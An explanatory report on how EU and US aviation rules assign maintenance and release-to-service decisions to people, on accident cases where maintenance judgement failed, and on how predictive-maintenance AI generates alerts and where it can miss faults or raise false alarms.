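# Human Oversight of AI in Aircraft Maintenance Decisions

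## Who decides that an aircraft is fit to fly, and where does AI enter?

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, repair, overhaul and replacement of parts that keeps an aircraft airworthy, that is, conforming to its approved design and safe to fly. Mechanics do some of this work between flights (line maintenance) and the heavier work in a hangar over days or weeks (base maintenance). The work ends with a release to service, a signed statement that the organisation did it properly and the aircraft may fly. Several people, often in more than one organisation, share the judgement behind that signature. AI systems now predict which parts will fail, mark damage in inspection images, search manuals and plan the work, so airlines and regulators have to decide how much of that judgement AI may take over.

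The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) sets the rules in Europe. Among its annexes, Part-M covers the upkeep of the aircraft over its life, Part-145 the organisations that maintain airliners, and Part-66 the licences of the engineers who work there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on all three. American airlines work under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, chiefly Part 43, on maintenance in general, and Part 121, on airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces both.

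Both systems give the airline the main responsibility for airworthiness. Guidance in EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)* calls the operator "ultimately responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft. In the US, Part 121 makes the airline "primarily responsible", as set out in *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

### From the maintenance programme to the gate

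The manufacturer issues instructions for keeping an aircraft type airworthy. In Europe, the airline's continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) is the approved body that decides what maintenance an aircraft needs and when. It turns the manufacturer's instructions into a maintenance programme, which lists the inspections and tasks for that aircraft and the interval for each. The aviation authority approves the programme. A CAMO may propose longer intervals than the manufacturer's if reviews of its own operating experience support them. It may also approve some amendments itself, under a procedure that the authority has accepted, but the European Commission's regulation does not allow it to extend the interval of a safety-related task this way.

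The American arrangement differs in form. *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2011), an FAA advisory circular, explains that the agency authorises an airline to use a maintenance programme rather than approving the programme itself. It does this through operations specifications, which set the terms and limits for that carrier.

Now suppose that a valve regulating the hot air an engine supplies to the cabin wears out before its next scheduled check and begins to close slowly. On an evening flight the crew notices a warning and writes it in the technical log, the record of flights, defects and postponed repairs that travels with the aircraft. The CAMO orders an investigation from a Part-145 organisation, whose planners must find the people, tools, parts, data and hangar space. Part-145 bars the organisation from starting until all of these are available, and its planners must take account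 of fatigue when they organise shifts.

A technician tests the valve. The manual gives a limit, say six seconds to close, and the valve takes eight. The technician may judge the valve only against current, applicable maintenance data, and any repair must follow approved data too. The measurement matters as well as the verdict. EASA's *Part-145*, a set of answers to questions from industry, says that mechanics who smooth out surface damage by removing a little metal must record the dimensions of the damage and of the material removed or remaining. A note that they followed the repair manual is not enough, partly because an auditor needs to be able to check whether they correctly judged the damage to be within limits. If an AI system returned "acceptable" with no supporting measurement, the auditor would have very little to check.

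Some inspections need a specialist. If the suspect part were a structural fitting that needed an ultrasonic scan for cracks, an inspector with a separate qualification in non-destructive testing would do the scan and sign off that task on the work order. Under EASA rules, the aircraft would still need a release to service signed by licensed certifying staff whom the organisation has authorised.

Suppose an aircraft due to leave at six in the morning has a valve that is out of limits, and the airport has no spare. Under European law, any defect that seriously endangers flight safety must be repaired before the next flight. Only certifying staff, or another person with specific authority under Part-M, can decide whether a defect is that serious and which repairs can wait. The exception is the minimum equipment list, an approved list of items that may be out of action for a limited time under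 stated conditions. If the list covers the valve, the pilot or the certifying staff may apply it directly. A planner may not make either decision. Any postponed repair goes into the aircraft's records, and the airline must complete it as soon as practicable and within the limits of the list or the manual.

Part 121 protects the inspector's judgement in another way. Each airline's manual must list the work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it (an independent inspection). The manual must also prevent production staff from overruling the inspector's decision. Only supervisors in the inspection unit, or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule it.

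After the release, the airline must ensure that a pilot or another qualified person inspects the aircraft before flight. The European regulation expressly excludes this check from its definition of maintenance.

### What the signature attests

Under point 145.A.50 of the European Commission's regulation, certifying staff issue the release on behalf of their organisation once they have verified that it has properly carried out all the maintenance the customer ordered and that there are "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". If the organisation cannot finish all the work, it may still release the aircraft within the aircraft's approved limitations, but it must record on the certificate that the work is incomplete.

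The American airworthiness release has four parts. Section 121.709, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires a certification that

- the work followed the airline's manual;
- an authorised person inspected every item that required inspection and found the work satisfactory;
- no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy;
- the aircraft is safe to operate, judged only with regard to the work just done.

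An airline may specify in its manual that a mechanic's signature stands for all four statements, rather than print them each time. Part 43 sets a tighter limit. Under the eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* (2026), a signature approves the aircraft for return to service "only for the work performed". Airlines with a continuous maintenance programme keep their records under Part 121 instead, but the third and fourth statements of their release contain similar limits.

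So the release covers only the work that somebody ordered and the problems that somebody knows about. If the crew had received no warning about the valve, a mechanic who changed a tyre that night could have signed a truthful release with the worn valve still on board. An AI system can therefore affect safety without playing any part in signing the release, because influencing what the CAMO orders or what the inspector notices changes what the signer can know.

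Signers already depend heavily on other people's reports. After base maintenance of a large aircraft, an engineer with a category C licence signs the release. Licensed engineers in categories B1 and B2 must first ensure that all the relevant tasks and inspections have met the required standard. The category C engineer checks that they have done so, confirms that the ordered work is complete and assesses the effect of anything left undone. The role does not require the category C engineer to have looked at the valve. The replacement valve comes with its own release, an EASA Form 1 from the workshop that overhauled it, and EASA notes that the workshop's signatory does not need a Part-66 licence. The workshop qualifies its own certifying staff under procedures that meet the authority's requirements.

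In Europe, the person who signs the release for the aircraft itself normally needs both a Part-66 licence and an authorisation from their employer that states its scope. The European Commission's regulation also requires a minimum age of 21, six months of relevant maintenance experience in any two-year period, and recurrent training that includes human factors. As exceptions, the organisation may issue a one-off authorisation for an aircraft stranded away from base, or a limited one to a pilot with enough practical training. In the United States, *Persons authorized to approve aircraft, airframes, aircraft engines, propellers, appliances* (CustomsMobile, 2026), a copy of section 43.7, allows only listed persons, including holders of a mechanic certificate, to approve return to service. An authorised certificated mechanic or repairman must sign the airline release, although a repair station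 outside the United States may authorise its own signatory.

These provisions don't explicitly forbid software to sign, but they tie the power to sign to things only a human can hold, such as a licence, a training record and a date of birth. The law would have to change for software to replace the signer, but it might already allow software to replace much of what the signer relies on.

The law is also changing. EU Regulation 2026/100 revises the rules on importing aircraft and periodically reviewing their airworthiness, and EASA's *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026) supplies guidance on it. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025) would affect the chain of decisions more directly by changing the points on responsibility, the maintenance programme, defects and release. It is still a proposal, so the existing text continues to bind airlines.

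### What an airline can hand to others

Airlines contract out a lot of maintenance, and the rules for doing so are the closest the law comes to a model for relying on someone else's judgement. Part 121 lets an airline arrange for another company to do the work, but the airline remains responsible. For scheduled maintenance, required inspections and other work that could endanger the aircraft, the airline must remain "directly in charge". According to the eCFR, this means that a representative of the airline must be available for consultation whenever a matter needs instruction or a decision, but need not watch the mechanic constantly.

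European law divides responsibility more finely. When an airline contracts its airworthiness management to a CAMO in the same corporate group, EASA considers the CAMO responsible for performing the tasks, but the airline remains ultimately responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. A Part-145 organisation can subcontract work, though not a complete base maintenance check or the full overhaul of an engine. The subcontractor's employee may sign the release if the Part-145 organisation has assessed and authorised that person, but the release is still issued under the Part-145 organisation's approval.

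EASA's *145.A.75 Privileges of the organisation* allows an organisation to subcontract work for which it lacks complete facilities, but it should keep enough expertise to determine whether the subcontractor meets the standard. It also needs a procedure for controlling the work, unless it can fully inspect the finished work on receipt. The same reasoning applies to AI, although a software supplier is not a maintenance subcontractor and these paragraphs do not govern the purchase of a prediction service. An airline that could no longer tell a good prediction from a bad one would still be responsible but would have no means of exercising that responsibility.

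### Four kinds of system, and four kinds of output

The CAMO uses failure-prediction software when it decides what work to order. The software compares sensor readings across many flights to estimate which parts are deteriorating. Image-reading systems work alongside the inspector, marking suspected damage in photographs or video. Document and language tools find, summarise or draft text from manuals and past records when a technician looks up a limit or a procedure. Work-planning systems match tasks to people, parts and hangar time, which is the planner's job.

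Existing rules already apply in each of these places. Part 121 requires airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a diversion airport to monitor the condition of their engines, and to describe the parameters, method of analysis and corrective action process. A machine-learning model could presumably serve as the method of analysis. Part-145 requires organisations to calibrate their test equipment to a recognised standard, which suits a torque wrench, but it is not obvious what calibration would mean for an image classifier. Work cards may be computer generated, but they must either transcribe the maintenance data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual, so a language tool that paraphrases the data would not meet the requirement.

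What a system produces matters as much as where it is used. A reading that the valve took eight seconds to close, up from five a month earlier, is information. "Replace the valve within twenty flights" is a recommendation. A decision is a commitment by someone with the authority to make it, such as to remove the valve tonight or keep flying with it until Thursday. An action changes the aircraft or the records and orders that govern it, as when a mechanic replaces the valve or software opens a work order and reserves a spare.

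Software that only supplies information can have the effect of a decision without anyone noticing. If a screen lists only the ten worst valves in the fleet and nobody ever scrolls further, the eleventh valve stays on its aircraft although no one decided that it should.

With a human in the loop, the system makes recommendations, and nothing takes effect until a person decides. For example, the software proposes a new valve, but no work order exists until an engineer approves it. Under human supervision of automatic action, the software opens the work order itself, and the engineer monitors a list of such orders and can cancel them. If the engineer is busy and does nothing, the work goes ahead only under the second arrangement. EASA's scale of AI levels, which runs from assistance to a person up to advanced automation, is based partly on this difference.

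Either arrangement has to cope with two kinds of error. A false alarm (a false positive) is a warning that a sound valve is failing, and the airline may pay for an unnecessary removal. A missed defect (a false negative) is a worn valve that triggers no warning. A human in the loop is much better placed to catch a false alarm, because it arrives as a proposal that someone has to accept and can question. A missed defect produces no proposal, so it is found only if someone examines the valve for another reason, most likely a scheduled inspection. That safeguard disappears if the regulator has granted maintenance credit, which lets monitoring replace the inspection. If no one examines the worn valve, it stays in service until the crew notices a problem or it fails, even though every release signed in the meantime can be truthful.

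## Which maintenance errors can destroy an aircraft?

If the worn valve fails in flight, the crew will probably shut off that supply of hot air and continue the flight, and the airline will lose some money. Certification rules reserve the word "catastrophic" for failure conditions that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Designers must show that no single failure in the aircraft's systems can cause such a condition, and that it is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to fly a billion hours.

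The figure holds only while maintenance keeps the parts in the condition the designers assumed. Structure such as a wing fitting is treated differently because an aircraft cannot carry a spare wing. Its safety depends largely on damage tolerance, the principle that an inspection must find a crack before it grows large enough to cause structural failure.

These protections can fail when inspectors miss a crack in a critical part, an airline waits too long between maintenance tasks, a mechanic repeats the same mistake on every engine, or engineers rate a known defect as less serious than it is. People made all the errors described below without AI.

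### Safety, cost and hidden failures

Manufacturers, airlines and regulators use a method called MSG-3, named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group, to work out the initial maintenance requirements for an airliner type. For each way a system can fail, analysts ask whether the crew would notice the failure during their normal duties (an "evident" failure) or not (a "hidden" one). They then ask whether an evident failure would directly endanger the aircraft, or whether a hidden one would endanger it if combined with one more failure.

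If a failure could affect safety, the maintenance programme must include a task that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no task can do that, the manufacturer must change the design. If a failure only costs money, a task is worth including only if it costs less than the failures it prevents. Software that predicts failures to save money is well suited to these cost-only failures. Average savings are a poor guide to the value of a safety task because one rare failure can outweigh them all.

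When a failure can stay hidden, the time between tests affects safety. Suppose that a main pump fails once in 10 million flight hours, and that a standby pump, which the crew never uses in normal flight, fails once in 100,000. Losing both would be catastrophic. If mechanics test the standby every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5% of the time on average (its failure rate multiplied by half the interval). The aircraft then loses both pumps about once in two billion hours, which meets the target. If mechanics test the same standby pump only every 10,000 hours, the aircraft loses both about once in 200 million hours, five times more often than the target allows.

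### A crack that passed six inspections

Damage-tolerance calculations depend on a similar assumption, that inspections miss cracks independently. Suppose a crack takes 9,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can reliably find to the size at which the part breaks. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives three chances to find it. Suppose also that each inspection has a 10% chance of missing the crack, although in practice detection becomes more likely as a crack grows. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three inspections miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is 10 in every 10,000 such cracks. If the misses come from one blind spot that recurs at every inspection, the chance is 10%, or 1,000 in every 10,000.

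Even a small blind spot can make repeated inspections much less effective. If inspectors can never see 2% of cracks, perhaps because a bracket covers them, and randomly miss enough of the others to bring the overall miss rate to 10%, about 2% of all cracks will escape three inspections. That is about twenty times the share that would escape if all misses were independent. Nobody could detect the blind spot from the 10% miss rate alone, because that rate is the same with or without it.

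United Airlines Flight 232 crashed after inspections repeatedly missed a crack in a fan disk, the heavy titanium hub that holds an engine's fan blades. On 19 July 1989 the disk broke apart in the tail engine of the DC-10, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1990) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents. The NTSB traced the crack to a flaw in the metal dating from manufacture, and found that the crack had begun to grow very early in the disk's 15,503 flights.

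United's inspectors had examined the disk six times with fluorescent penetrant. An inspector applies a dye that seeps into cracks, washes the surface, and adds a powder that draws out the remaining dye, making it visible. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was almost half an inch long. Investigators found traces of chemicals used in penetrant fluid on the fracture surface, which showed that the dye had entered the crack, but the inspector had still passed the disk. According to the NTSB's full accident report, the crack would normally have been detectable at several earlier inspections too, although the unusual metal around the flaw may have made it harder to see.

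The NTSB could not establish why the last inspector missed the crack. The disk hung from a cable that hid part of the central bore, and the inspector may not have turned it to check the hidden part. Loose powder may have covered the crack. Or the inspector may have given the bore only a cursory look because inspectors rarely found cracks there. This last explanation is the biggest problem for the arithmetic above, because each inspector who finds nothing in the bore gives the next one another reason not to look hard.

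The NTSB called for research into automated inspection and for a "second set of eyes" on critical parts. Automation could have helped here, since a machine can turn the disk the same way every time and inspect the bore without lapses in attention. But an image-reading system could also miss bore cracks if its developers trained it on very few examples. That flaw would affect every workshop that used the software, whereas one inspector's bad habit affects only one. A second inspector who relied on the same software would not provide an independent check.

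### An interval stretched too far

Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The MD-83 had a jackscrew, a threaded rod turning in a nut, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to pitch the nose up or down. The threads in the nut wore away and failed in flight. The NTSB blamed insufficient lubrication and named two longer intervals between maintenance tasks, both approved by the FAA, as contributing factors.

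Extending the time between greasings made it more likely that one missed or inadequate greasing would cause excessive wear. Extending the time between end play checks, which measure how loosely the nut sits on the screw, meant that the wear could continue to failure without anyone having the opportunity to detect it. The aircraft had its last end play check in September 1997, 28 months before the crash, at 17,699 flight hours, according to Code7700, an aviation reference site that cites the accident report.

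Shortly after the accident, Alaska attributed its long lubrication interval to "demonstrated reliability" (The Seattle Times, *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska*, 2000). The NTSB later found that the FAA had repeatedly allowed less frequent greasing and checking without good reason (The Seattle Times, *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*, 2002).

An AI system that sets intervals from fleet records could easily repeat the inference from past reliability. If a part fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*), which stays above 5% until *rN* reaches about 3. Three million trouble-free hours therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one failure per million hours, which is a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Those hours also all accumulated under the old interval,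 and wear may progress differently under a longer one.

The records can also be misleading. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a page of lessons from the accident, notes that dry residue plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the nut. A system relying on a work record marked "lubricated" could not have detected whether the grease had reached the threads.

A system that tracked end play from one check to the next might have detected unusual wear and recommended an earlier check. But each extension of the check interval would have left it with fewer measurements to work from.

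### The same mistake on every engine

An aircraft with three engines can normally survive the loss of one, but this protection is lost if the same cause disables all three. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The crew shut down the middle engine after a low oil pressure warning and turned back. Warnings then came on for the other two engines. According to the NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, one failed at 9:28 and the other at 9:33, while the crew was trying to restart the middle engine. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted it. They landed on that one engine, and nobody was hurt.

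Mechanics had fitted the chip detectors on all three engines without their O-ring seals, so the oil leaked out. A chip detector is a magnetic plug in the oil system that mechanics remove at intervals to look for metal particles, an early sign of engine trouble. An inspection meant to catch engine problems had therefore nearly brought the aircraft down. In its *Aircraft Accident Report*, the NTSB blamed the mechanics for departing from the installation procedure, supervisors for repeatedly failing to enforce it, and Eastern's management for its response to earlier incidents.

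The NTSB counted 12 earlier cases of oil loss on Eastern's engines of this type between September 1981 and May 1983. Nine involved defective seals, or chip detectors that were missing or badly installed. In three cases, mechanics had left out the seals and the crew had to shut down an engine. The NTSB faulted FAA inspectors for not assessing the significance of these incidents. Software that groups similar reports could have shown the nine cases together, but someone would still have had to see that an error made on one engine could just as easily be made on three.

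The University of Bielefeld's *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure* points out that the incident was not computer-related. In a common mode failure, a single cause defeats several backups at once, and software could produce the same result more efficiently. If a language tool omitted the seals from a work card, every mechanic who followed the card would make the same mistake.

For twin-engine aircraft on long routes, American rules now restrict work on the equivalent critical systems of both engines during the same maintenance visit. If the airline cannot avoid it, a different technician must do the work on each engine, or a second qualified person must supervise. This makes it less likely that one mechanic's error will affect both engines, but an error in an instruction that an AI tool gave to both mechanics could still do so unless whoever checked the work used the original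 manual.

### A known defect with the wrong rating

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In closing remarks at the hearing in May 2026, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to publish its final report by May 2027 at the latest. The evidence already public covers in some detail who knew what about the part that failed.

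At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a ring called the race. A bolt through the bearing connects the pylon to the wing. On the crashed aircraft, the race had split in two. Fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading, had started around the race's whole circumference and covered about 75% of the fracture surface, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Investigators also found fatigue cracks in both lugs.

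Boeing, which took over responsibility for the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known about broken races for 23 years. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), based on the hearing, says that an operator reported a race broken in half and a bent lug in 2002. In September 2007 a repair company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety review board rated the problem "not a safety issue", on the reasoning that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail. Its analysis showed practically no growth in the lug crack and concluded that if one lug broke the other would hold, but both broke in the accident.

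Boeing also relied on visual inspections. It assumed that a trained mechanic would see the assembly every 30 months, because a general and a detailed inspection would each be done every 60 months on staggered schedules. UPS's programme allowed 72 months between inspections of each type. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, mechanics last did both inspections on the accident aircraft in October 2021, four years before the crash. They greased the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash, but that task did not include inspecting for a broken race.

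The rating then affected what Boeing told airlines about the bearing. Boeing used service letters, which manufacturers typically use for routine information, instead of a service bulletin, which signals a potentially serious problem. In the 2008 letter, Boeing described one incident and left out the cracked lug. In the 2011 letter, it described four failures, again without mentioning lug damage, and told operators that a bearing failure would not create a "safety of flight condition". UPS reviewed both letters and decided that no action was needed.

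But Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had identified failures of the bearing race as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin.

ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports on documents that the NTSB released in July 2026. Boeing had added an improved inspection procedure to the maintenance manual, but UPS said Boeing never added it to the federally approved schedule that would have made it mandatory. UPS never required it either, citing Boeing's safety rating. The company that maintained the aircraft said UPS had asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure. UPS and the maintenance company both complained that Boeing's letter called existing inspections sufficient while also recommending changes to them.

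Another decision postponed what might have been the best chance of finding the cracks, a more thorough inspection of the lugs. The inspection was originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise that threshold to 29,260, based on a fatigue-life calculation made for certification, and the FAA agreed. The accident aircraft had made 21,043 flights, so under the original threshold the inspection would have been due 1,143 flights earlier, although nobody yet knows whether the cracks would have been detectable then.

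Earlier failures gave little support for waiting so long. In AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, safety engineer Teresa Konopka lists five broken races reported before the application. They broke at between 6,058 and 13,650 flights, well short of even the old threshold.

The parts' classifications may have contributed. Structural rules give special attention to principal structural elements, which carry significant loads and could cause a catastrophe if they failed from fatigue. Aviation Week reports that the pylon's supplier put the lugs in this category but not the bearing. Konopka writes that the lugs were also rated secondary. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, the hearing considered whether the bearing should have been in the higher category, which fits Aviation Week's account better. Either way, a break in the bearing, supposedly a secondary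 part, could overload the lugs that held the engine on.

Before the accident, an AI search of the old McDonnell Douglas archive might have shown an engineer that the 1980 bulletin and the 2011 letter contradicted each other. Finding the pattern in the incident reports would have been harder. The NTSB identified ten earlier bearing failures, of which seven had been reported to Boeing and four to the FAA. Only two were reported to both and one to neither, so no search of a single organisation's records could have found all ten. UPS could not have learned of the lug crack from Boeing's letters, because Boeing had left it out.

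A system trained on past safety ratings might well have repeated the mistake, because it would have learned from examples in which experts had marked a broken race "not a safety issue". Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement, and 50 to 100 of them lead to mandatory action, so software that ranked the reports could save a lot of work. To be useful in a case like this one, it would have to send the physical evidence (a cracked lug after 6,058 flights) back to an engineer even when experts had already decided that the problem was not a safety issue.

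Airworthiness managers still worry about errors of judgement like this, but do not rank them near the top. *CAMO Risks 2025* (2026), a survey by the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, ranks risks by how commonly organisations selected them, not by how dangerous they are. Missed tasks and poor forecasting came eighth, while wrongly assessed defects came 28th and wrongly evaluated bulletins and mandatory directives came 34th.

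### When a false alarm does harm

When a part's failure would be catastrophic, an airline should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one defect. A false alarm wastes time and money but doesn't endanger the aircraft if someone can resolve it without disturbing anything the aircraft needs to fly. For example, if software wrongly flags the hot-air valve as slow, a technician times it and finds that it closes in five seconds, and the airline loses only an hour.

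Checking a part is dangerous when it means taking something important apart. In 1979 the left engine and pylon of American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, separated during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. According to Guzzetti, the airline had removed that engine to inspect the same kind of bearing that later failed on the UPS aircraft. Mechanics damaged the aircraft by using a forklift improperly to put the engine back. The concern about the bearing was genuine, but removing the engine because of a false alarm would have carried the same risk.

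Extra warnings improve safety only if they prevent more dangerous faults than the resulting maintenance introduces. Suppose a monitoring system prompts 1,000 engine removals, of which only ten find real defects, and one removal in 5,000 introduces a dangerous fault that nobody catches before flight. On average, the removals create 0.2 dangerous faults. If each real defect had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming dangerous before the next inspection, the system prevents an average of 0.5 dangerous faults and improves safety. If the chance was 1 in 100, it prevents only 0.1 and makes the airline less safe.

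An airline can shift that balance without making the software more accurate. A technician can check a warning with a borescope (a camera on a thin probe) or a second sensor before anyone removes an engine. Independent inspection after refitting catches some of the maintenance errors. Assigning the engines to different mechanics or different nights also helps, because having the same mechanic work on all of them in one night recreates the conditions of Eastern 855.

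## How do systems predict failures from sensor data, and what do they miss?

A monitoring system goes from a sensor reading to a recommendation in several steps, and evidence of a fault can get lost at any of them. How the system carries out these steps largely determines whether it prevents more faults than it introduces.

### From sensor to suggested task

For example, sensors near the valve that regulates hot air from the engine measure pressure, temperature and the valve's position. El Mir, King and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (2023) that sensor readings on an Airbus A320 travel over a data bus, the shared link between the aircraft's electronic units, to a unit that manages the data.

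Airlines can usually get sensor data quickly or in detail, but not both. Three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025), compare the options in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*. An aircraft can send short "snapshot" reports by satellite during the flight, but these contain the fewest measurements. A full-flight recording typically has one reading per second, but the files are so large that the aircraft sends them only on the ground, and the analysis may arrive a day or two later. Newer aircraft such as the 737 MAX can also do some of the analysis on board. If a valve sticks for half a second between two readings, a full-flight recording may contain no trace of it.

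The software then needs a model of normal behaviour. A temperature reading means little on its own because it changes with engine thrust, altitude and weather. Engineers train the model on flights by healthy aircraft so that it can estimate what the sensor should read in given conditions. If the model expects 360°F and the sensor reads 372°F, the software tracks the 12-degree deviation rather than the temperature itself.

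The next step is to set the threshold for an alert. Suppose that deviations on healthy aircraft follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. About one healthy reading in 740 would then exceed a threshold of 12 degrees by chance. Raising the threshold to 16 degrees would cut that to about one in 32,000, but a slowly deteriorating valve would be in worse condition by the time it triggered an alert.

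When the deviation crosses the threshold, perhaps on several flights in a row, the software issues an alert with a suggested task, such as "inspect the actuator within ten flights". Engineers usually choose that task when they design the alert. So far the system has only detected that something is wrong now, which El Mir and colleagues call condition monitoring. Predictive maintenance also forecasts when the part will fail.

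### How long does the part have left?

Remaining useful life is the number of flights or hours before a part stops meeting its requirements. The simplest estimate extends a trend. If a valve takes five seconds to close, the limit is six, and it slows by 0.02 seconds per flight, it has 50 flights left. But measurements vary from flight to flight, so the rate is uncertain. If it could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds per flight, the valve has between 25 and 100 flights left. A planner who books the work for flight 50 could be 25 flights too late, so the early end of the range matters more than the middle.

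Where no sensor shows a trend, analysts can use the part's age. *Insights into Integrated Engine Maintenance Modelling* (Lehmann, 2026) describes the approach at the German Aerospace Center. Its model assumes a constant failure rate for parts that mechanics can swap at the gate, so an old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. For the rotating parts of an engine, it uses the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts surviving to age *t* is e^(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*). The scale *η* sets how long parts typically last, and a shape *β* above 1 means that the risk of failure rises with age.

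With *η* at 10,000 flights and *β* at 3, a new part has about a 0.1% chance of failing in its first 1,000 flights. A part that has survived 8,000 flights has about a 20% chance of failing in the next 1,000. About four in five of these older parts would survive those flights, so an airline that replaced them all would mostly be discarding sound parts. El Mir and colleagues think airlines must be willing to remove serviceable parts, at some short-term cost, to benefit fully from prediction.

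These figures also depend on where the aircraft flies. According to industry figures cited by Lehmann, a current engine stays on the wing for about 17,000 flights in benign conditions but only 8,000 in harsh ones. An estimate based on one airline's gentle routes could be dangerously optimistic for an airline that flies in harsher conditions.

Published research on remaining useful life often relies on simulated engines. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) is about predicting the remaining life of combat aircraft engines, but its data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of a commercial turbofan. The easier of the study's two data sets has 100 training engines, all at sea level and all with the same compressor fault. The harder one has 249, with six flight conditions and two kinds of fault. The simulator runs every training engine to failure, so the researchers know exactly how long each one had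 left. A good score means the method can recover the wear NASA programmed into the simulation, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work on an airline's engines, where mechanics replace parts early and there are more than two kinds of fault.

Researchers have recently begun to use better data. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) uses records of compressors that ran to failure in service, collected through Collins Aerospace's monitoring system. Such records are rare because companies keep them private and the parts last a long time. Confidentiality prevented the researchers from naming the aircraft type or fleet size, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the results would apply elsewhere. *Pneuma* (October 2026) offers the first large public data set of this kind from mainline commercial aircraft. It has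 more than 920 million time steps from the bleed-air systems (which take hot compressed air from the engines) of four aircraft types in routine service.

### Nineteen real faults and a thousand false alarms

Engineers judge alerts mainly by three measures. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real fault. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real faults that trigger an alert. Lead time is how long before the failure the alert arrives. An alert one hour before failure counts towards recall but is little help to a planner who needs two days to get a spare.

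Precision can be very low even when the software seems excellent. Suppose it checks 100,000 components, 20 of which are faulty. With 95% sensitivity, it finds 19 of the faults and misses one. If it also flags 1% of the 99,980 sound components, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alerts are genuine. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system, because software that never issued an alert would be right 99.98% of the time.

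Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold or by requiring two alerts in a row. The table compares these options, assuming that the higher threshold cuts sensitivity to 80% and that errors on successive checks are independent.

| Rule for issuing an alert | Real faults found | Missed defects | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading over the threshold | 19 | 1 | about 1,000 | 2% |
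| One reading over a higher threshold | 16 | 4 | about 100 | 14% |
| Two readings in a row over the original threshold | 18 | 2 | about 10 | 64% |

The last option looks by far the best, but its advantage, like that of repeated crack inspections, depends on the errors being independent. A faulty temperature sensor will give the same wrong reading on the next flight, and the software will count it as confirmation. Waiting for a second reading also uses up lead time.

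The higher threshold misses four defects instead of one, which would be a bad tradeoff for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

### The life of an alert

Even a good alert eventually stops being useful. Sindewald and colleagues divide an alert's life into development, service and obsolescence, and illustrate these stages with the 737 MAX's fan air modulating valve, which controls the cooling air that keeps hot air from the engine below 390°F.

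Maintenance warnings related to the valve had become a leading cause of schedule interruptions across the 737 MAX fleet. The supplier found that the main reason for the warnings was a torn seal in the actuator, which moves the valve. Boeing's engineers now knew which fault to look for, and the aircraft already measured the relevant pressures, temperatures and valve position. Their first alert used full-flight recordings to detect a seal that was starting to tear, with a delay of one or two days. Boeing then created an on-board version that could raise the alert immediately.

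The supplier later modified the valve to make the seal much less likely to tear. This made the alerts obsolete on modified valves, so Boeing began suppressing them for airlines that reported making the change. So many valves needed modifying that the work took years and was still going on in 2025. Airlines then asked for an alert for the modified valve, but its failure modes "are not as clear". Boeing expects to need a new measurement of the electric current in the motors that control the valves, and the supplier is changing the controller to transmit it. Retraining the old model would not have been enough, because the fault it detected had largely disappeared and the aircraft did not yet transmit data that might reveal how the modified valve fails.

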